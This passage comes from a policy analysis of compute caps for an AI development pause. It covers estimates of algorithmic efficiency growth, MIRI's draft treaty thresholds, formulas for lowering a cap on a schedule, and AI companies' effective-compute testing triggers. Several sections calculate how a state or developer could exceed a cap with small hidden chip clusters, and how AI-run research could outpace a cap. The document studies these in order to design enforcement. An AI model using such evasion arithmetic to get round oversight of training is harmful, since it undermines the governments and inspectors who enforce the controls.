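Even if the extrapolation is right, it undermines some of the earlier estimates much more than others. The threefold-a-year baseline covers both the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, and its formula counts any efficiency those changes gained from larger runs as progress over time. The catch-up estimates for 2023 to 2025 begin after both changes. They also compare models of equal capability, and the later model was trained with less compute, so a larger run cannot explain its advantage. The same is true of the two Qwen models compared earlier, both of which are Transformers.

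Some of the newer gains may still depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with the size of the run, one estimating it at sevenfold at 10²² FLOP and the other at twentyfold at 10²⁰. Forethought suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning also grows with scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward success, and small models level off early. But these gains have already appeared in runs below a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, learned to reason well on less compute than that, though with help from a larger model.

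Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose developers had trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer at a larger size each year without improving it. Its efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A forecast for a pause should therefore start from the best methods in use when the pause begins.

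### If research runs on compute

Growing compute could also have sped up the search for better methods, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

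The model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and the efficiency multiplier, here called A, improves through research:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute spent on experiments, λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, A settles into growing at λ ÷ β times the growth rate of E. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

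s × (growth rate of training compute + λ/β × growth rate of E)

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, the horizon grows half as fast too.

Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where the method stays fixed while compute varies. The horizon rose with compute at roughly the same slope in both families (s of about 0.45), although the gains tended to level off in the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

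They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model predicts that AI systems will reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the systems must succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay grows to seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens during the slowdown. These dates extrapolate a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months. The horizon has grown faster since, so the delays are more informative than the dates.

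OpenAI projects that compute growth will slow, whereas a pause might hold compute constant. In the model, research with constant experimental compute still improves algorithmic efficiency, A, but by a smaller percentage each year. If A is tripling annually when the freeze begins, λ is 1, and λ ÷ β is 0.95 (a figure that Whitfill and colleagues borrow from an estimate for OpenAI), efficiency would be 2.1 times its starting level after one year, 3.1 times after two and 6.2 times after five. Without the freeze, it would be 3, 9 and 243 times its starting level. The value of λ is only for illustration, but if anything like this is right, freezing all research compute would keep a compute cap effective for far longer.

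But a cap on the size of training runs would still let research compute grow. In one part of their analysis, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute and that experiments take most of the rest. A pause would forbid the large training runs, and presumably some large experiments, but a company could still use its chips for thousands of runs just below the cap. In this model, efficiency depends on E alone, so a run-size cap that lets E keep growing would not slow efficiency growth. A drafter who wants the slowdown the model predicts would also have to limit total research compute.

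The model also leaves out researchers. In a variant that includes them, halving compute growth while staff numbers keep rising reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but the variant covers only ordinary growth in staff. The main model assumes that experimental compute is the bottleneck, which rules out a runaway increase in efficiency from AI systems doing the research, so it provides no evidence on whether that would happen.

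Efficiency growth might also slow only after a delay. Whitfill and colleagues expect it to adjust to a change in compute growth over months, or somewhat longer when compute grows slowly. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess of two to three years for the lag between slower growth in compute and slower progress in AI. Researchers would begin a pause with untested ideas and with methods they had used only in large models. A drafter should plan on efficiency growing at the old rate for at least the first couple of years.

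### What researchers can discover with little compute

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers needed to develop new methods. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the total speed of the chips used.

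About half of the innovations used less compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no compute. These were mostly faster ways to do the same calculations, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, which needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s, though only for short tests.

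The Transformer, the most valuable improvement of the past decade, took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on one machine with eight chips, but most of its value came from using it in much larger runs. This resolves much of the apparent conflict between Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues. A cap on run size restricts the use of such a method much more than its discovery. The Chinchilla rule was harder to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that it took a series of very large training runs to reveal the mistake in the earlier rule.

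The compute needed for new innovations is rising. Excluding innovations that used almost no compute, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research. He means a limit on a developer's total compute over a given period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. His figures sum all the runs in a paper, so a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on each run would still allow the median 2028 project.

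His figures omit failed experiments and later full-scale tests, both of which can use far more compute than the published experiments. They also omit post-training and anything companies kept secret. But developers had plenty of compute in those years and little reason to use it sparingly. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ones sooner. The catalogue also counts innovations without measuring how much each improved efficiency, so half the innovations could account for much more or much less than half the gain.

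A cap would remove one obstacle to research, which is that developers who keep increasing the size of their runs have to guess which methods will still work at the next size. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Under a cap, developers could test a method at the largest size they will be allowed to use.

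### Compute-dependent and compute-independent advances

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) classifies improvements by how their benefits vary with size. Compute-independent advances give similar gains at every size, while compute-dependent advances give large gains at big sizes but help little, or even do harm, at small ones. The paper classes the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and sparse attention (in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) as compute-dependent. Its examples of compute-independent advances include layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and rotary embeddings, which encode each token's position.

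Researchers tested several methods on two sizes of small language model. The compute-independent methods together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one performing about the same as the baseline. The researchers concluded that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it.

The distinction is useful for setting a cap only if it specifies how much compute the advances need. Sanderson and colleagues calculate that the Transformer was already more than twenty times as efficient as its best rival at French translation in a run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run at a 10²⁴ FLOP cap is about 300,000 times larger. They expect the biggest benefits of mixture-of-experts in runs above 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that is also below the cap. Developers under the cap can use all of these advances and lose only the compute-dependent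 gains that need a run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

FlashAttention, another of their compute-independent examples, lets chips finish the same calculation sooner. It does not lower the FLOP count, but it lets a small cluster complete a larger run in a year, so improvements of this kind matter for the monitoring limit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that they always reach a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its rated speed. It estimates the possible gain at perhaps twentyfold over a hasty first version and threefold once developers have made the easy improvements.

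### Better data

Better data may have contributed more to efficiency gains than better network designs, and a compute cap does little to stop developers from collecting it. Beren Millidge makes the case for data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). According to Epoch AI's summary, developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they pay heavily for it. The data supplier Surge AI reported more than $1 billion in revenue.

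*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a direct test. The team took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching recipes between the same years was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase.

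With both changes together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so the compute savings clearly overlap. The article describes the gains as mostly independent, but that finding is about how they add up in test scores.

A rougher comparison gives a similar rate. Nanochat, a recent hobby-scale model, matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits that 600-fold fall in cost, largely by guesswork, into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from faster use of it, 5-fold from better learning methods and 8-fold from better data. Learning methods and data together account for 40-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

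These rates are well below the tenfold central figure for catch-up progress. They come from very small models and leave out most recent changes, including reinforcement learning and training on text written by stronger models. They are best read as a lower bound on the progress that would continue if the size of training runs stayed fixed.

It is less clear whether data would keep improving at this pace near the cap. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same stock of web pages, and developers can only improve a selection so far. Strict filtering also helps small models most. A large model can learn from mediocre text, and it performs worse if filtering leaves so little that it must train on the same pages dozens of times. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most common web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor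 of three, although the newest dataset's developers claimed a tenfold gain for it.

Developers can get around the limited stock of text by paying experts to write more, building tasks for reinforcement learning, or generating text with models. None of this requires a training run above the cap. Epoch AI thinks better data is also the more likely explanation for recent gains that came without much growth in training compute, a pattern that scale-dependent methods don't explain.

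### Learning from models that already exist

Developers can distill existing models without any new discovery, and the DistilBERT and Qwen examples showed how much compute this can save. Epoch AI notes that estimates usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model, so the benefit of the teacher's compute is counted as an efficiency gain. If the teacher was trained before the pause, that compute has already been used and a cap can't limit it.

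However, Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to match the teacher model's capabilities but does not by itself take the student beyond the teacher. A pause would allow no new teachers above the cap, so gains from distillation should shrink as small models approach the best existing ones. Catching up could take several years if the gap is large at the start, but it would happen faster if companies released stronger models they had kept for internal use, or if those models were stolen.

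Weaker developers can also improve several-fold by copying the much better methods that stronger ones have already shown to work. Publications and staff who change jobs spread this knowledge without any large training run. Copying alone does not lower the minimum compute needed by the best developer, but it increases the number of developers who can do as well, which matters if the pause depends on watching a few companies. That minimum could also fall, because the leading companies would shift their best methods and staff from frontier models to getting the most out of permitted runs.

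### Research done by AI systems

A training cap would not restrict running trained models, so companies could still use their existing models to develop better methods. Each improvement could produce a better model under the cap, which would do better research. People who study this loop describe it with a number r, the return to research effort. If total research effort to date doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Ten times the effort therefore gives about 3.2 times the efficiency if r is 0.5, 10 times if r is 1, and about 32 times if r is 1.5. If r is above 1 and AI systems have taken over the research, the loop speeds up.

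Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI explains that most of them assume efficiency has risen threefold a year. If the true figure is nearer tenfold, past research achieved more than people thought, and r should be several times higher. But the estimates also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting for that lowers r. The newsletter's writer now thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance of a hundred-thousandfold efficiency gain in one year once AI systems do the research. In the earlier example, where the cap is a hundredth of the compute needed for a dangerous capability, a gain that fast would defeat the cap within months.

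Improving data may be the easiest part of research to automate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that many past improvements to datasets are the kind an automated researcher could find by training small models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Those runs would all be far below the compute cap. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow the loop but not prevent it from accelerating.

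The strongest check on AI-run research is the supply of chips. AI systems doing research need chips to run and more chips for their experiments, so a limit on total compute would restrict both uses, but a limit on only the largest training run would not. Past rates of efficiency gain are a poorer guide to AI-run research than to any other source of gain, because human researchers did most of the work behind those rates.

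### Which gains a cap reaches

| Source of gain | Effect of a cap on run size | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods that work better in larger runs | Stops the gain from growing | None needed |
| New methods that pay off only above the cap | Blocks their use and makes them harder to find | They may pay off after the pause |
| New methods that work in permitted runs | Little | Research compute and staff |
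| Better data | Little | Supply of good text, cost of experts |
| Distillation | Prevents new teachers above the cap | The best existing model |
| Copying proven methods | None | Ends when followers catch up |
| AI-run research | None directly | Chips for inference and experiments |

How much of a slowdown a drafter can assume depends on the aim of the cap. If the aim is to keep an existing capability out of reach, the most important sources of efficiency gains are distillation, copying and better data, which a cap hardly limits. Tenfold a year remains a sensible assumption for the first two or three years. If the aim is to prevent capabilities that no model has yet, there are no stronger models to distil from, so a slowdown is more plausible. At 1.57-fold a year, permitted developers would need about ten years to make up a hundredfold gap in efficiency, compared with two years at tenfold.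 Basing a cap on the ten-year figure would be reckless while AI systems are allowed to do unlimited research, but a government that also restricted total research compute would have some reason to expect its cap to last longer than past rates suggest.

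## Lowering the cap on a schedule

If better methods let developers get more out of each operation, a government can permit fewer operations. In the simplest version, the cap falls each year by the same factor that efficiency rises, so the strongest model anyone may train stays about as capable as it was at the start of the pause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought this idea to a wide audience in a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which governments would lower over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. He didn't specify a starting figure or a rate of reduction. Later that year, an open letter advocating an international AI treaty called for global compute thresholds and a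 procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. Under such a procedure, somebody has to decide how far the threshold falls, and on what evidence.

### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's researchers supplied numbers two years later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The main limits are these:

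| Training run | FLOP | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| New model | above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| New model | up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | above 10²³ | Forbidden |

Before a training run in the monitored band can start, the country concerned must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical authority, and provide all the code and data and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. The authority can ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt particular uses, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit.

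Developers often train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but let a chip work about twice as fast. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so nobody can double the size of a permitted run by switching formats.

The limit on further training exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Companies have released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of these models, and nobody can prevent people from using them, but inspectors who monitor large clusters can stop anyone from improving them with a lot more training.

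This limit also needs to be lowered over time. A developer who adds 10²³ FLOP to a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP starts from a base that the main cap would not have allowed, and better post-training methods let the same allowance add more capability each year.

### Why MIRI starts below the frontier

Developers had gone well past 10²⁴ FLOP before MIRI proposed it as a limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the limit with the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), two open models of 2025 that were not far behind the best. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

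MIRI sets the limit so low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. A developer can use small runs and a scaling law to predict a larger model's loss, but nobody can reliably forecast from that loss what the model will be able to do in the world. The loss prediction also holds only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares governments to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is, and so should brake hard.

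The best existing models might already be close to an unacceptable level of capability. When MIRI wrote, AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also thought it plausible that AI systems could do frontier AI research by themselves within a couple of years. It hopes the best existing model is still below the unacceptable level, but it doesn't know by how much, so it would keep new models below the frontier as a precaution. A government worried about job losses might want an even tighter limit, since a small improvement on existing models could greatly affect employment.

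*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason, based on the risk of cheating. Each new model helps researchers build the next one, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability should take less time than the fifth before it. If a pause begins at a higher level of capability, a government that breaks the agreement needs less time to make the same advance, and other governments have less time to notice and respond.

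However, a low cap is harder to police. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ on 1,000. MIRI accepts this disadvantage but gives it little weight. A low cap also requires persuading countries to give up something they already do. Scher and colleagues find precedents for this in arms control. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to get under the agreed limits.

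The starting margin is smaller than it appears because algorithms will keep improving before the treaty takes effect. MIRI expected that to happen one to two years after it wrote, and warned that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable by then, perhaps much more. If efficiency rises threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run after two years is equivalent to a 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP run at the start, which is more compute than was used for either of the two models the cap was supposed to stay below. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, it is equivalent to a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The schedule should therefore start from the date of the evidence used to set the first cap, even if the treaty takes effect much later.

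### How fast the cap must fall

Let g be the factor by which efficiency rises each year and C₀ the cap at the start. After t years, a run of C FLOP has an effective compute of C × gᵗ, with the best recipes of the starting date as the reference. To hold that product at C₀, the cap must be

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

The table shows what this means for a cap that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years after the start | Efficiency rises 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year |
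|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 5 × 10²² |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 10²² | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |

If the cap falls threefold a year, it reaches 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years. This takes about 2 years at tenfold a year and 1.5 years at twentyfold. MIRI would not regulate developers below 10²² FLOP.

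If a government never lowers the cap, developers eventually catch up with the old frontier. Suppose the largest run before the pause used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the cap. A permitted run would match it after about 5.7 years if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, 2.7 years at tenfold or 2.1 years at twentyfold. Even if the old frontier run had been ten times larger, catching up would take only another 2.1 years at threefold, one year at tenfold or nine months at twentyfold.

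Getting the rate wrong is expensive because the error compounds. If the schedule assumes a yearly factor a and the true factor is g, permitted effective compute after t years is

C₀ × (g / a)ᵗ

If the schedule assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year but the true rate is tenfold, developers can legally train with 3.3 times the intended effective compute after one year, 11 times after two and 37 times after three. To correct this after two years, the government would have to cut the cap elevenfold at once and then follow the steeper schedule. If the schedule assumes tenfold and the true rate is threefold, the cap after three years is 37 times too strict, at 10²¹ FLOP when 3.7 × 10²² would have been enough.

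Lowering the cap too slowly is the worse error, since a government can raise a cap that is too strict but can't recall a dangerous model. Barnett classifies algorithmic progress itself as almost impossible to reverse. But lowering the cap too quickly prevents people from training useful models, and the cap soon reaches sizes that inspectors can't detect.

All of these figures assume that efficiency rises at a constant rate. That rate can change gradually, as discussed earlier, but efficiency can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, equal to roughly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A similar discovery during a pause would suddenly put a smooth schedule about two years behind.

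The formula also assumes that the cap falls every day, but a real cap will fall in steps. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year and the cap falls yearly, the largest run permitted just before a cut has ten times the effective compute of the largest run permitted just after the previous cut. Quarterly steps reduce that factor to 1.8. To keep effective compute from ever exceeding C₀, a drafter should set each step at the formula's value for the end of the period. With yearly steps, the cap in the example would then start at 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴.

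The law must also say which cap applies to a run that is under way when a cut takes effect. The cap in force when the run started seems reasonable, since the developer chose the recipe then and gets no benefit from methods that others discover later. That holds only if the developer can't switch to a better recipe during the run. Scher and colleagues would have the Coalition Technical Body approve a set of small permissible changes before training begins, which would prevent most such switches in monitored runs.

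### Who may lower the cap

MIRI's draft lets officials change all of its thresholds but sets no timetable. The technical authority proposes changes, and an Executive Council, whose members would initially be the United States and China, can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical authority can change a threshold immediately. That change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either country can block approval.

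Thirty days is long enough to stop a training run but may be too short to settle a dispute about evidence. If a new method made training ten times more efficient and one of the two governments refused to confirm the cut, the cap would return to its old level while the new method remained in use. The drafters could instead let an emergency cut stand until the Council votes to undo it. That would give a technical official considerable power over two large countries, and both might refuse to sign.

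An automatic schedule lowers the cap without anyone having to act. It is also the easiest rule to plan for, because developers know years ahead what they will be allowed to train. A rival government can compare a declared run with the published cap. The weakness is that the schedule may rest on a bad forecast.

Periodic review by experts can correct the forecast, but slowly. If permitted effective compute is growing tenfold a year, it rises by about a fifth every month that a review is late. The reviewers also need to know how much compute recent models took, and the companies under review hold most of that information.

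With an automatic schedule, companies have a strong reason to lobby over the starting value and the rate while lawmakers are drafting the law. After that, they must get the law changed to win relief. Under periodic review, the old cap stays in place when the reviewers fail to agree. A fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve, so a company that wants looser rules only has to cause delay. An emergency cut leaves little time for lobbying beforehand, but under MIRI's rules a company would then have thirty days to win over just one of two governments.

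A regulator's power to adjust a threshold can draw criticism. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an early reaction to the FRONTIER Act, a frontier AI safety bill introduced in the US Congress by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. According to the first analysis he saw, the bill would not kill open-source AI but was still awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. A published schedule would partly address that complaint by giving the regulator less discretion.

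The EU can already change a compute threshold without passing a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, directs the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when technical developments, such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

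At tenfold a year, efficiency rises 1.8-fold in those three months and 3.2-fold in six. That delay is tolerable for a threshold that triggers duties to test and report. For a ban, the body in the Commission's role would need to allow for the delay when setting the new value, or make a provisional cut while the objection period ran. The Commission can also raise its threshold, and may have good reason to if ordinary models grow past 10²⁵ FLOP, because its task is to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art. A pause law that borrowed the procedure would instead have to state that its purpose is to keep permitted capability from rising.

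The arrangement most likely to hold would lower the cap automatically unless reviewers decided to slow the schedule. A sensible default is a tenfold cut each year, which matches the middle of the working range for catch-up progress. Reviewers could slow the cuts if they found good evidence that efficiency was rising less quickly, but if they disagreed, the cuts would continue as scheduled. Emergency powers would then be needed only for sudden jumps in efficiency.

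### How low a cap can go

Drafters can lower a cap as far as they like, but inspectors can enforce it only against training runs they can find. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so the lowest cap that inspectors can enforce everywhere depends on what someone could train on a cluster of that size.

Scher and colleagues calculate this from the chip's speed. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. They assume 8-bit training at half the rated speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 989 trillion operations per second, so sixteen chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ and reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in 730 days. With 16-bit numbers, also at half the rated speed, both runs would take twice as long.

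MIRI points out that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that somebody might detect it. But the same 16 chips can perform 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the starting cap, in one year. The cap falls to that level in less than eight months if the schedule is based on threefold progress, and in less than four if it is based on tenfold progress. From then on, a developer with a small hidden cluster can exceed the cap within a year. By the third year of the tenfold schedule, when the cap is 10²¹ FLOP, the same cluster can exceed it in less than a day.

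States could lower the cluster limit at the same rate as the cap. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would then fall below a single chip after 2.5 years at threefold a year and 1.2 years at tenfold. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could keep enforcing the limit as it fell. They think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that even the limit of 16 probably isn't reliably enforceable. The draft mentions a limit of 8 as a possible revision, but halving the limit would offset less than eight months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year and less than four months at tenfold.

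Controlling the supply of chips is another way to restrict small clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods for AI agreements, covers tracking chips from the few factories that can make them, to keep any from reaching hidden sites. Chips are easier to divert, for instance during transport, when a violator needs fewer of them, but the paper finds no cluster size at which tracking fundamentally stops working. *Is a pause enforceable? New paper out*, a forum post announcing the survey, suggests that for every policy there may still be a size of run too small to regulate. Tracking new chips also doesn't cover chips people already own.

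Once the cap falls below the detectable size, inspectors can still enforce it in the monitored data centres, where the largest companies do their work, and most companies would probably obey the law elsewhere too. But the pause no longer gives one government much assurance that another is complying, because a state could run a secret project on hardware that nobody inspects.

A second difficulty arises when the cap falls to 10²² FLOP, which is MIRI's monitored threshold. The technical authority is supposed to learn how fast efficiency is rising by examining the models that developers train between that threshold and the cap. Once the two meet, every permitted run is exempt from oversight and the authority loses that evidence. Lowering the monitored threshold as well would preserve a range of monitored runs, but MIRI chose 10²² partly so that hobbyists wouldn't break the rules by accident.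 At 10²¹, someone with a single H100 would need official approval for any run longer than about twelve days.

### How long a pause could last

Lowering the cap on a schedule can hold permitted capability steady only until the cap reaches training runs too small for inspectors to detect. Gains in algorithmic efficiency therefore limit how long a pause can last, unless governments also restrict research or remove the hardware.

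In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". States would stop the production of chips capable of training frontier models and allow chips that can only run approved models. The old chips would go out of service as the new ones became available.

In a 2026 op-ed in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, three of the authors (Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday) estimate that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training efficiency improves. They also acknowledge that cheating could become easier to hide as training algorithms improve. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday puts the length at "maybe 10 years" and says the full ten years would require both the United States and China to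 take part.

The op-ed does not give a rate of efficiency growth for that decade, but one can work out roughly what it requires. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he argues that cheating on that scale would be very hard to hide. The table starts from 100,000 chips and shows how many chips of the same kind a violator would need to match that model in the same time.

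| Years into the pause | Efficiency rises 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 41,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 410 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 2 | less than 1 |

The left-hand rate is the lower bound from the small-scale experiments described earlier. At that rate, a violator would still need more than a thousand chips after ten years, but if efficiency tripled each year, two chips would be enough. The number of chips needed would stay above 100 for the whole decade only if efficiency at most doubled each year.

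If detecting large clusters were the only safeguard, ten years would be plausible only with much slower progress than the catch-up estimates suggest. Under the hardwired pause, the shrinking stock of training chips would be another safeguard. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a hidden stock would also wear out unless its owner could replace it. The op-ed accepts that states might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. With tenfold progress a year, that census would soon have to account for very small numbers of chips.

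If states keep making training-capable chips, hardware growth shortens a pause further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Because the world's compute keeps growing while both sides comply, a country that starts cheating late in the pause can reach the frozen frontier in less time than one that starts early, even with the same capability gap to close. A schedule based only on algorithmic progress would not account for this growth. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council limit the number of AI chips produced each year, which addresses hardware growth directly, so the schedule would only have to account for algorithmic efficiency.

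## Setting the cap as a multiple of an existing model

A published schedule depends on a forecast of how fast efficiency will rise. A drafter can avoid the forecast by defining the cap in terms of a model that already exists, for example as a tenth of the compute behind the largest model of 2026. A limit of this type is a relative trigger, and it can take three forms:

- a multiple of the training FLOP of the largest model;
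- a multiple of the effective compute of a chosen model;
- a rank or percentile, such as the twenty largest models ever trained or the top 5% of those released in the past year.

A cap set as a multiple of an existing model's raw FLOP requires only a count of training operations. A cap set as a multiple of the model's effective compute also requires an efficiency multiplier, measured against that model's training recipe. A cap set by rank or percentile requires a list of everyone's models and their training compute.

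Companies and researchers developed these triggers mostly to decide which models to test or report while training runs were growing. The triggers work differently once a pause stops that growth.

### Testing intervals at AI companies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments that took effect on 19 September 2023, included an early relative trigger (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities every time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It planned to track effective compute through measures such as held-out loss.

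Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety buffer, aiming for its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed the trigger could then quadruple its effective compute before the next test and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level. For more dangerous models, Anthropic thought it might test at every doubling.

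The buffer requirement lasted about a year. Anthropic (2026), in its public record of changes to the policy, admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure. It also lengthened the three-month testing interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

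Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. A model needed a new assessment if it was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests, or if six months of post-training improvements had built up. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them.

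Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains the fourfold interval or any other effective-compute interval. The company now promises a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, used a shorter interval. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, quotes its promise to test "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". OpenAI replaced the beta with a second version in April 2025, so the beta is no longer in force either. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also used effective compute to time its tests, and secondary accounts usually give its interval as sixfold. That number is worth checking against the framework before citing it, because it is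 easy to confuse with Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

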